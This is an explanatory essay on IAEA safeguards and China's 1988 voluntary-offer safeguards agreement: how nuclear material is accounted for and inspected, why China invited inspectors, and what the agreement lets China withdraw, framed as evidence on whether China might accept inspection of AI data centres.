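# China's IAEA Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol, and What They Suggest About Inspection of AI Data Centres

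## What are IAEA safeguards, and why do they bind nuclear-weapon states differently?

Safeguards are the accounting checks, monitoring and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Most countries admit IAEA inspectors because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges them to. The treaty does not require the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to open their civilian industries to inspection. China nevertheless signed an agreement in 1988 that lets the IAEA inspect civilian facilities from a list that China draws up, and in 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol, a supplement under which it supplies further information. China's behaviour under these two agreements is limited evidence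 about whether it would let foreign inspectors into the data centres that train and run AI systems.

The value of that evidence depends partly on what the inspectors came to check, which varies a good deal between types of safeguards agreement.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Safeguards begin with the operator's records of the nuclear material that a reactor or fuel plant holds, receives and ships. The government passes these figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the material itself. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) describes the usual sequence, in which a state submits an initial report of its nuclear material, the IAEA verifies it, and later reports and inspections keep the inventory up to date.

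For accounting purposes a plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", zones whose boundaries let the operator measure whatever crosses them. At intervals the operator takes stock and calculates a balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If the stocktaking finds 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. This gap does not prove diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use to make weapons, because instruments have errors and material settles in pipes and filters. Inspectors check whether such causes explain the gap and compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (8 kg for plutonium). At a plant that processes several tonnes of plutonium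 a year, a measurement error well below one per cent exceeds that amount, so inspectors need other methods as well as the accounts.

Inspectors also cannot measure everything. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, reproduced by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, has technical clauses that largely follow the model for other states. It provides for random sampling, independent measurements by the IAEA, and a focus on the fuel-cycle stages that yield material readily usable in weapons.

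Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a store of plutonium is intact and the camera recorded no movement, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. If the seal is broken, they have to measure again. An IAEA paper for its General Conference also lists monitors of movement, radiation and reactor power. It sets two goals for inspection, which are to confirm that the plant's records are correct and to do so early enough to discover a loss before the missing material is made into a bomb.

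Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples. These measures don't physically stop a government from misusing its nuclear material. An IAEA booklet from 2002 describes the system as an early warning mechanism, which other governments may or may not act on.

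### The treaty's two classes of state

The IAEA's Statute lets it apply safeguards but does not oblige members to accept them, so inspections require a separate agreement with each state (IAEA, 2021). For most states, the obligation to accept safeguards comes from the NPT. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it first tested a weapon in October 1964. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since.

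Article III of the treaty requires only "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party" to accept safeguards. The full clause, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, limits the purpose of inspections to verifying that the state is keeping its promises under the treaty, so as to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy to weapons. A state must open negotiations on its safeguards agreement no later than the day it deposits its ratification, and conclude them within 18 months.

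Leaving the nuclear-weapon states out of mandatory inspections is logical because the treaty does not forbid them to have weapons. An inspector who saw plutonium pass from a Chinese or American power reactor into a military programme would not, on that ground alone, have found a breach of the treaty. Governments whose industries had to undergo inspections resented this reasoning, and their complaint led to the voluntary offers.

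### Comprehensive agreements, item-specific agreements and the Additional Protocol

Non-nuclear-weapon states sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (INFCIRC/153), dates from the early 1970s. Under it, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes, whether on its territory, elsewhere under its jurisdiction or in operations it controls abroad. Because the agreement covers everything, having undeclared material is itself a violation.

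In practice, inspectors long checked only what states had declared. The weakness of this approach became clear in 1991, when the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its comprehensive agreement was in force. In 1993 the IAEA began "Programme 93+2" to strengthen safeguards, and in 1995 its Board of Governors reaffirmed that inspectors should verify that declarations were complete as well as correct (US Department of Energy, 2021). Some of the new measures needed further legal authority, so the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997.

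The model text requires a state to declare all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle, including activities that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors had routinely gone only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. Under the model text, they may request "complementary access" to any place on a nuclear site and to other locations connected with the fuel cycle. If a state cannot provide this access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

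The protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude. With a comprehensive agreement alone, the IAEA concludes each year that a state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It also looks for signs of hidden work, but says that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that there is none. With both instruments in force, it can eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It must first compare the state's declarations with inspection results, open sources and information from third parties, and resolve any inconsistencies, which takes years. The Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad reported in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* that 75 of the 138 states with both instruments had the broader conclusion for 2025.

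Under the older item-specific agreements, a state accepts safeguards only on particular facilities, material or equipment. A typical case is a reactor that a foreign supplier sold on condition of inspection. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the rules behind these agreements, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 of September 1968. India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT, have agreements of this type. The IAEA checks that nobody has diverted the listed material or misused the listed facilities, and its conclusion covers only the listed items.

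India also has an Additional Protocol, but the IAEA's conclusion for India in 2023 was the same as for the other two, confined to the items under safeguards. This is relevant to China because a protocol supplements the underlying agreement and cannot make up for one that covers only part of a country's nuclear industry. According to an IAEA page, a state with a comprehensive agreement that concludes a protocol must accept the whole model text, while states with item-specific or voluntary-offer agreements choose which measures to accept. All five nuclear-weapon states have accepted some measures, but how much they accepted varies widely.

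### Why the nuclear-weapon states made offers

During the NPT negotiations in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear-weapon states of the European Community opposed the safeguards article, as much for commercial as for political reasons. They expected inspectors to interfere with the efficient running of their plants and learn industrial secrets from their facilities and records, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced neither problem. Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, by the end of the year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty's acceptance by the major industrial countries.

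President Lyndon Johnson broke the impasse on 2 December 1967 by promising that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed how much the offers mattered to them. The preamble to the later American agreement states that the US offer was meant to encourage wide adherence to the treaty by showing other states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

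Inspecting every facility covered by the two offers would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget, because the United States and Britain would have had as many facilities open to inspection as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Australia, supported by Italy, Japan and West Germany, proposed that the IAEA carry out full inspections only at plants that were of advanced design or mattered in international competition. It could do less elsewhere, since the purpose was to share the burden fairly and a well-chosen sample would be enough for that.

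A voluntary-offer agreement therefore works in two steps. The state lists the facilities where safeguards may be applied (the offered facilities), and the IAEA chooses which of them to safeguard (the selected facilities). When the American agreement took effect, the United States listed more than 200 facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA selected two power reactors and one fuel fabrication plant for full inspection, and until 1988 it replaced them with others about every two years. A second, lighter tier required some plants to submit design information and accounting reports without routine inspections. By the end of 1984 every commercial American plant that made fuel for power reactors had come under one tier or the other. This spread the burden across the industry reasonably well, but it did very little to check the American nuclear complex, which it was not designed to do.

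The offers have had other uses. From August 1983 to July 1985, inspectors had unannounced, though infrequent, access to the halls of a centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was full of sensitive technology. The IAEA's *Legally Bound* notes that the agency safeguards large amounts of plutonium in the United Kingdom. The agency can also save effort by verifying and sealing shipments bound for countries under comprehensive safeguards before they leave a nuclear-weapon state.

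### Why the conclusion stops at selected facilities

The IAEA has a narrower task under a voluntary offer than elsewhere. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* describes that task as verifying that the material stays in peaceful activities and that the state withdraws it from safeguards only as the agreement allows. The United States, for example, may take a facility off its list if the facility becomes associated with activities of direct national security significance. It may also move nuclear material from a listed plant to any other place, including one closed to inspectors, and its agreement does not limit what it then does with the material. China's agreement has its own withdrawal terms.

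The IAEA words its findings accordingly. For 2023 it reported no indication of "undeclared withdrawal" from safeguards in the five states, and concluded that the material under safeguards in selected facilities had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. It used the same wording for 2024 and 2025. A government could therefore give notice, withdraw a tonne of plutonium from a selected facility and make weapons from it without making that year's conclusion false.

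The IAEA could not draw a broader conclusion about a nuclear-weapon state, because it has no verified initial inventory of all the state's civilian material and so cannot judge whether the declared part is complete. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the IAEA does not have access to all the nuclear facilities in these countries. In 2024 the five states had only ten selected facilities between them, the same number as in 2023, according to JAEA, Japan's state nuclear research agency. The IAEA says it worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024.

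A loss of access has different consequences under a comprehensive agreement, as Iran's case shows. In June 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the IAEA's Board that Iran had kept inspectors away from its most sensitive sites for a year. Their statement, published by the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), said the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 on declared material that it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Board had already found Iran in non-compliance in 2025. A nuclear-weapon state that gave proper notice and closed a selected facility to inspectors would not face such a finding, because it would not have breached its agreement.

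Britain's agreement came into force first, in 1978, followed by those of the United States on 9 December 1980, France in 1981 and the Soviet Union in 1985. China's came last, in 1989, when China had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose negotiation had prompted the first offers.

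## Why did China invite inspectors after years of rejecting the non-proliferation regime?

For most of the Cold War, China rejected the idea that anyone should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In 1961 Premier Zhou Enlai said that nuclear war would become less likely if every country had them. When governments began signing the NPT in 1968, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called it "a big nuclear collusion of the United States and the Soviet Union". *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials, attributes these views mainly to China's wish to build its own bomb without constraints. American nuclear threats in the 1950s had given China a motive to build one, and China saw the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests as an attempt to stop it. Communist ideology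 mattered too, though less. In 1963 the government said that nuclear weapons in socialist hands helped peace.

China's practice became more cautious after it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help others make atomic bombs, and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt in the late 1960s and Libya in 1970. By the early 1970s its leaders were worried that Japan might acquire nuclear weapons, but they kept criticising the treaty. They argued that the superpowers' growing arsenals drove other countries to seek nuclear weapons, so the superpowers had to disarm before anyone could control the spread. This argument also relieved China of most of the responsibility. Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, was still making a version of it in June 1985, three months before China offered to admit inspectors.

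### From IAEA membership to the treaty

China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, a few months after the members voted to admit it, but membership did not by itself bring inspectors. On 24 September 1985, at the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna, Zhou Ping, a vice-minister of nuclear industry, announced that China would voluntarily place some of its civilian facilities under safeguards "in due course". He did not name any plants. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that the news surprised delegates. Inspectors had made their first visit to civilian facilities in the Soviet Union the month before, which left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that had not submitted any such facilities to safeguards.

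China and the IAEA took three more years to produce the text of a safeguards agreement. They signed it on 20 September 1988, and it entered into force on 18 September 1989. China joined the NPT only in March 1992, two and a half years after the agreement took effect, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008).

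Accepting some inspection before joining the NPT suited Chinese politics. Medeiros argues that joining in the early 1980s would have been too visible a break with Mao's policies, at a time when Deng Xiaoping was consolidating power and pushing through controversial economic reforms. A voluntary offer let China accept some inspection while still calling the treaty unfair.

China's own explanation was brief. In the IAEA record of the 1985 speech, Zhou presented the offer as part of a peaceful nuclear policy and stressed that it came from "China's independent foreign policy", not from "any bilateral negotiations". Much of the rest of the speech was about nuclear energy. He described plans for power stations in Guangdong and eastern China, where industry was short of electricity, and listed nuclear cooperation agreements with eight countries, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the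 United States. He also complained that safeguards were taking a rapidly growing share of the IAEA's budget while developing countries received too little technical assistance.

The preamble to the 1988 agreement, printed in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), states more formally that China made its offer in order to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and support the aims of the IAEA's Statute. It does not mention the NPT, since China had not joined the treaty and could hardly repeat the American aim of encouraging others to join. It also states that the agreement's objective is "necessarily different" from that of agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, and that the IAEA should spend no more on it than that objective requires, which is consistent with Zhou's earlier complaint about the budget.

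China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later wrote that China declared in 1985 that it would submit "its civilian nuclear facilities" to safeguards, but Zhou's announcement covered only some of them.

### Reactors, exports and the American agreement

When China opened its economy at the end of the 1970s, it had a nuclear industry of 100,000 to 150,000 people who worked almost entirely for the military. Deng wanted to quadruple the country's output in twenty years, but power shortages were already leaving factories idle. The government therefore planned to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 and to move much of the industry to civilian work. China could not yet design or manufacture the reactors it needed. French, West German, Japanese and Soviet suppliers were bidding for the projects, but Chinese officials particularly wanted American technology. Most of the competing Western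 designs derived from it, and American companies had experience transferring complete reactor plans to foreign customers.

American companies could not sell China reactors until the two governments had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement. Talks began in autumn 1981 but soon stalled over China's nuclear exports. Chinese companies were selling uranium or heavy water, which some reactors use to produce plutonium from natural uranium, to Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and India without requiring IAEA safeguards. Medeiros attributes most of these sales to a search for foreign currency, which fits China's sale of between 130 and 250 tonnes of heavy water to India, its rival, from 1982 to 1987. But China had strategic reasons to help Pakistan balance India, and a US State Department intelligence assessment of June 1983 concluded that China had assisted Pakistan's effort to develop a nuclear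 weapons capability.

The United States tied the agreement to changes in these policies and made clear that it expected China to join the IAEA. Britain and France attached the same condition to their own nuclear trade agreements. China announced in summer 1983 that it would apply, and talks with Washington resumed in July. When the IAEA's members voted to admit China that October, Chinese officials promised to require safeguards on all nuclear exports, a condition they had refused in 1982. Premier Zhao Ziyang went further in a toast at the White House in January 1984, saying that China did not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation, engage in it, or help other countries develop nuclear weapons.

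The two governments initialled the agreement in April 1984, during President Ronald Reagan's visit to Beijing. Reports then emerged that Chinese scientists had recently visited Kahuta, the enrichment plant at the centre of Pakistan's weapons programme. The Reagan administration stopped work on the agreement to seek firmer promises. In spring 1985 an American envoy, Richard Kennedy, went to Beijing with a written summary of what he understood China to have promised. Chinese officials would not sign it, though Kennedy later testified that they had accepted its content orally.

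The governments signed the agreement in July 1985, and Reagan sent it to Congress on 24 July. China announced its offer in Vienna exactly two months later, while Congress was still reviewing the text. Observers noticed the timing, and the editors of *International Legal Materials* added a note about the offer when they printed the agreement as *China-United States* (1985). Congress approved the agreement in December but required the president to certify certain facts about China's non-proliferation record before trade could begin. Reagan was unwilling to do so, and the agreement went unused until the two governments revived it in 1997 and 1998.

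Zhou Ping repeated the substance of Zhao's toast in Vienna, and the preamble to the 1988 safeguards agreement begins with much the same words, followed by the promise to require safeguards on exports. China had given these assurances while it was trying to buy American reactors, and they became part of its stated grounds for admitting inspectors. This is reason to doubt Zhou's claim that the decision had nothing to do with bilateral negotiations. It does not show that the United States demanded the offer, and Medeiros does not trace the offer to any particular American request.

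### Competing explanations

Scholars have attributed China's entry into the non-proliferation regime to its need for foreign technology, its concern for its international image, American pressure, and a gradual change of mind among Chinese officials. If China admitted inspectors because it wanted to buy reactors, it would probably need a comparable reward to admit them to AI data centres. It might accept a smaller reward if its officials came to think that inspection made China safer.

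China's need for technology best explains its early steps. Foreign suppliers treated IAEA membership as a normal condition of nuclear trade, and China joined when it wanted to buy. The Ministry of Nuclear Industry, which stood to gain most, handled China's dealings with the IAEA and ran its own mission in Vienna, separate from the Foreign Ministry's. The 1988 agreement also lets China ask the IAEA to cover nuclear material that must be safeguarded under another agreement, which is useful because suppliers might insist on inspection.

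The political scientist Hu Weixing makes a related argument that China's civilian nuclear industry pressed for tighter export controls so that it could obtain foreign reactor technology. Medeiros objects that the industry's motives were mixed, because its companies kept pursuing business with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan after China had joined the IAEA and the NPT. This objection weakens Hu's account of export controls more than it weakens a commercial explanation of the safeguards offer, since a company keen to sell abroad could also welcome inspectors at home if their presence helped it import reactors. Commercial motives are much less helpful in explaining why China joined the NPT, because it had already traded for years without being a member.

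The timing of the offer fits a concern for China's image. In September 1985 the NPT had 130 parties, who had just finished a review conference. Japan told the IAEA's General Conference that it had appealed to all nuclear-weapon states to accept voluntary safeguards on all their peaceful facilities, and it welcomed the Soviet response. China could expect credit for following the Soviet example while giving up little. Western diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that they saw the offer as a way to increase international confidence in China. They also mentioned its ambitious nuclear power programme, so they linked image with commerce. At the United Nations General Assembly that autumn, one delegate welcomed the Soviet and Chinese moves as a sign of confidence in safeguards. But Iran's delegate, who spoke directly after Zhou in Vienna, called safeguards at a few installations in certain nuclear-weapon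 states "totally inadequate and superfluous".

China was also joining many other international agreements at the time. The Chinese foreign ministry's list shows that China acceded to the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty in 1983, and to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. It signed protocols to the treaty for a nuclear-free South Pacific in 1987. None of these was a condition for buying a reactor. Medeiros reads the work of Wendy Frieman, and of Michael Swaine and Alastair Iain Johnston, as suggesting that China's non-proliferation commitments were part of this general integration into the international community and did not depend on American pressure. He accepts that this integration explains much of China's decision to join the IAEA and the NPT, but thinks it cannot explain how China came to carry out its commitments.

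He argues that American policy had a large and lasting influence, and he separates changes that probably would not have happened without the United States from those that it only hastened or deepened. His best examples of the first kind include China's limits on nuclear trade with Algeria, Iran and Pakistan. He claims only that American policy "likely accelerated" the timing of China's IAEA membership. He writes that the decision to join the NPT had little to do with specific American policies and came from changes in how China saw arms control, the treaty's international support and its own security. In his view, the safeguards offer had no downside for China and was probably an attempt to reduce the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states. This evidence suggests that American pressure influenced China's nuclear exports more than its decision to invite inspectors.

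The later dates also fit poorly with a simple bargain between Beijing and Washington. The safeguards agreement entered into force three months after the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989, which badly damaged relations with the United States. China's decision to join the NPT came in 1991, a year of open dispute over its nuclear exports and trade status. Both steps could still have been attempts to repair relations, and some scholars attribute the NPT decision to China's wish to escape its isolation after 1989. But that explanation concerns China's standing with many governments, not just the United States.

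China itself came to prefer the explanation that it had learned the value of the non-proliferation regime. *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article by the state broadcaster CGTN, says that China realised in the 1980s that the treaty was essentially good for world peace and development. Few people in the government could have reached this conclusion early in the decade. The Foreign Ministry set up a small disarmament division only in 1982, and Medeiros found that no Chinese official in the early and mid-1980s had particular expertise in nuclear non-proliferation. The ministry's disarmament staff took no part in the talks with the United States, and expertise in safeguards began to develop in the nuclear industry after China had joined the IAEA. Learning is therefore a poor explanation for the 1985 offer, although it may have contributed to the decision to join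 the NPT six years later.

Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, has studied this possibility more closely than most. The Fairbank Center's profile, *Alastair Iain Johnston*, lists among his subjects socialization theory, the idea that states pick up beliefs and habits from the institutions they join. His book *Social States* (2008) is about China in international institutions from 1980 to 2000. The distinction in the title of his 1996 article, "Learning Versus Adaptation", is useful here. A government that has learned has new aims, whereas one that has adapted pursues its old aims by new means.

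The Algerian reactor dispute looks more like adaptation. In early 1991 American officials became alarmed that China was building a research reactor there without safeguards, apparently contrary to its promise about exports. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the two countries had signed their agreement in February 1983, before China joined the IAEA, so the question of safeguards had not arisen. Algeria soon agreed to put the reactor under safeguards. The reply was legally careful, and China had not entirely hidden the project, since it had given Kennedy a copy of the contract in 1988. But if Chinese officials had come to see uninspected reactors as a danger, they could have asked Algeria to accept safeguards at any time in the previous seven years.

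Evidence from much later also casts doubt on the learning explanation. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, reported that Chinese strategists generally view arms control "through a strongly realpolitik prism", or as a contest for power. But these strategists were discussing limits on China's own arsenal. They could consistently resist those limits and still believe that China is safer when other countries do not acquire nuclear weapons.

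The two ministries' internal papers from 1983 to 1985 would be the best evidence, because they would show whether officials discussed the offer as a condition of trade, a diplomatic gesture or a security measure. China's later conduct is a less direct test. If China mainly wanted access to technology, it would probably have offered the plants that foreign suppliers wanted inspected and few others. If it was mainly concerned with its image, it would have wanted its offer to look respectable beside those of the other nuclear-weapon states. If its officials had come to value inspection for its own sake, they would probably have added plants over time even when nobody offered anything in return.

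## What does the 1988 agreement let inspectors do, and what can China withdraw?

A Chinese plant comes under safeguards when China lists it and the IAEA selects it, and China can withdraw it at any time by giving notice. While under safeguards, the plant is inspected in much the same way as a similar plant in Japan or Germany. The IAEA published the agreement in October 1989 as INFCIRC/369. Most of the procedures in its 90 articles come from the model text for non-nuclear-weapon states.

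To see how the articles fit together, suppose that a civilian enrichment plant in China takes in 900 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share. The plant ships out 100 tonnes enriched to 4%, which suits power reactors, and 800 tonnes of leftover "tails" at 0.3%. Weapons generally need uranium enriched to about 90%, but plants of this kind can in principle enrich the 4% product further.

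### From China's list to the first inspection

The agreement covers nuclear material in peaceful facilities that China designates on its territory. Under Article 1, China had to give the IAEA a list of these facilities when the agreement took effect. The article does not set a minimum number or require China to include any particular type of plant. China may add or remove facilities whenever it sees fit. The IAEA has no right under this agreement to inspect an enrichment plant that China has never listed.

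Once a plant is on the list, China cannot veto its selection for inspection. Under Article 2, the IAEA chooses plants from the list "from time to time", and a plant is selected when China receives the IAEA's notice. Until then, China does not have to report on the material inside or admit inspectors. The IAEA can also drop a plant by notice, and it does not have to keep any particular number under inspection. China could therefore offer many facilities and still receive very little inspection.

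After the IAEA selects a plant, China must send an initial report, written in Chinese, on all the nuclear material there within 30 days of the end of the month of selection. If the IAEA selected the enrichment plant on 10 March, the report would give the stock on 31 March and be due by 30 April. China must also supply design information as soon as possible after selection. This covers the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the form and flow of its nuclear material, and how the operator measures that material. Inspectors may visit to check that the information is accurate.

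The IAEA uses the design information to divide the plant into material balance areas and to choose the strategic points where inspectors will work. China and the IAEA then write these details into "subsidiary arrangements", which include an attachment for each facility, according to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. They must make every effort to bring the arrangements for a new plant into effect within 90 days of its selection.

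Article 40 lets the IAEA start work before the arrangements are ready, so China could not keep inspectors out by negotiating slowly. Inspectors have wider access at this stage than later. Until the two sides agree on the strategic points, inspectors checking the initial report may go to any place where that report, or an inspection connected with it, shows that safeguarded nuclear material is present.

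After that, China must report each month's stock changes within 30 days after the month ends, and send a full material balance within 30 days of each stocktaking. It must keep the underlying records for at least five years. It must also send a special report without delay if it believes that the plant has lost more material than the agreed limits allow, or if a barrier has changed so that someone could remove material without authorization.

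Safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing. They begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. China can also ask the IAEA to exempt material, up to a national total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined (with the uranium weighted by enrichment) and ten tonnes of natural uranium. This exemption matters little, because one kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity.

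### What inspectors may do inside the plant

Inspectors first carry out "ad hoc" inspections to check the initial report and any changes since China wrote it. In the routine inspections that follow, they check the accounts against the plant's records and the material itself. They may also check the calibration of the plant's instruments and obtain duplicate samples. At the enrichment plant, they could weigh a cylinder of uranium and have a sample analysed to check that it contains 4% uranium-235. They may attach seals or install their own equipment where the subsidiary arrangements provide for it.

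On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the agreed strategic points and consult the records. A strategic point is a place where inspectors can make a key measurement or use devices such as seals and cameras. China can also ask the IAEA to draw a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process. Inspectors would then measure what enters and leaves that area without learning the details of the process. At the enrichment plant, for example, they could check cylinders at the entrance and exit of a hall without seeing the machines inside.

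China has several other protections:

- The IAEA needs its consent to every inspector. It sends China the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and China has 30 days to reply. China can object to an inspector later as well, and the IAEA must then cancel the designation.
- China's representatives may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay or obstruct them. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, and have to ask the operator to carry out any step they need.
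- The IAEA may request only the minimum information that it needs. If China considers a design document particularly sensitive, IAEA staff must read it on premises under Chinese jurisdiction. China need not hand over a copy, but has to keep the document available for them to consult again.
- The IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may give specific details to its Board of Governors and to staff who need them, but it can publish even a summary of the material under safeguards only if the Board so decides and China agrees.

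A government could use the consent rule to obstruct inspections by repeatedly rejecting inspectors. Article 9 partly deals with this by requiring the IAEA's Director General to refer repeated refusals to the Board if they impede inspections. Under Article 74, China may also decide that exceptional circumstances call for important limits on inspectors' access, but it must then promptly agree on other arrangements that let the IAEA do its job, and the Director General reports each arrangement to the Board. China can therefore restrict inspection, but it cannot easily do so without the Board's 34 or so other member governments finding out.

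Under the 1988 agreement, the IAEA must give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection at the enrichment plant or at a power reactor. It must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at sealed stores of such material. The notice names the inspectors, the plant and the period of the visit.

The IAEA may also carry out some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice at plants that hold or process more than a small amount of material. The surprise is limited because the IAEA must take account of the plant's operating programme and, where possible, tell China from time to time the general periods in which it plans announced and unannounced inspections. China must also have approved the inspectors and issued their visas beforehand. Even so, an operator who knew only that inspectors might arrive during a given period would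 find it hard to prepare the plant to mislead them.

If the IAEA cannot do its job with the reports and routine visits alone, it can ask for a special inspection. The two sides must consult at once, after which the IAEA may make extra inspections. It needs China's agreement to see additional information or enter places outside the normal limits. A dispute about whether it needs this access can go to the Board or to arbitration, but if the matter is urgent, the Board can call on China to act before the dispute is settled.

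### How many days of inspection the agreement allows

Articles 77 and 78 limit the time that inspectors may spend on routine inspections at each plant. The limits are measured in inspector-days. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, so two inspectors who spend five days at a plant use ten inspector-days. An inspector-year is 300 inspector-days.

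The limit depends partly on how useful the material would be to someone making a weapon. The agreement measures this in effective kilograms:

- One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram.
- For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction.
- For uranium at or below 0.5%, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by 0.00005.

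Squaring the enrichment makes a tonne of uranium enriched to 90% count as 810 effective kilograms, compared with 1.6 for a tonne enriched to 4%.

The calculation uses the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger. Throughput means everything that leaves the plant in a year when it runs at its rated capacity, so for the enrichment plant it includes the tails (assume that the stock is smaller):

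*product: 100,000 kg × 0.04² = 160 effective kilograms*

*tails: 800,000 kg × 0.00005 = 40 effective kilograms*

The total is 200. A plant of this type gets a third of an inspector-year, or 100 days, plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram:

*100 + (0.4 × 200) = 180 inspector-days a year*

A reactor with more than five effective kilograms has a ceiling of one sixth of an inspector-year, regardless of its size. For plants that use plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling in days is 30 times the square root of the effective kilograms, but never less than one and a half inspector-years, or 450 days. The table adds a hypothetical plant that processes 400 kg of plutonium a year.

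| Hypothetical plant | Effective kilograms | Calculation | Maximum inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | more than 5 | 300 ÷ 6 | 50 |
| Enrichment plant with 4% product | 200 | 100 + (0.4 × 200) | 180 |
| Plutonium plant | 400 | 30 × √400 | 600 |

With 180 days, the IAEA could have one inspector at the enrichment plant roughly every other day, or send teams of three for 60 days. At the plutonium plant, it could keep an inspector on site every day of the year and still have more than 200 days left. If the enrichment plant started making uranium above 5%, its ceiling would rise to at least 450 days and the notice period would fall from a week to 24 hours. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms (equivalent to about three tonnes of 4% uranium) gets one routine inspection a year.

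These numbers are maximums, and the IAEA may well inspect much less. Article 76 requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum that works, considering, among other things, the form of the material, the quality of China's accounting and how independent that accounting is of the plant's operator. If China thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on certain plants, it can ask for consultations. China had the advantage of choosing which plants to offer, but it did not obtain a lower ceiling for any of them, because the formulas are the same as in the model agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states.

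### How China can withdraw material or a whole plant

Suppose China wants to take 20 tonnes of 4% uranium out of the enrichment plant. Under Articles 12 and 35, it notifies the IAEA of the plant, the date, and the quantity and composition of the material. Safeguards on the uranium end when it leaves the plant. China does not need permission, and the agreement does not require it to explain why it wants the uranium or where it is taking it. The IAEA has no right to follow the uranium to an unlisted place or to check later that it is still in peaceful use.

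China must normally give this notice in advance, but the agreement sets no minimum period, so a message the day before would apparently be enough. China may also skip advance notice in "exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define. The IAEA could dispute China's reading of the term, but only after China had withdrawn the uranium.

Article 34 lets China remove the whole plant in much the same way. China sends a notice that identifies the plant, the date of removal and the material inside. The plant comes off the list on that date, and safeguards on its contents end. If the IAEA had not selected the plant, China only has to give the plant's name and the date of removal.

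China can also withdraw material for civilian use. The agreement applies to material only while it is in selected facilities, so uranium that moves from a selected enrichment plant to an unselected fuel factory leaves safeguards even if it ends up in a power station. If the IAEA had selected no other plant that received this uranium, most of the 100 tonnes could leave safeguards each year through routine transfers. China may also export the uranium, but it would normally have to tell the IAEA at least ten days before sending more than one effective kilogram (625 kg of uranium enriched to 4%) to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes.

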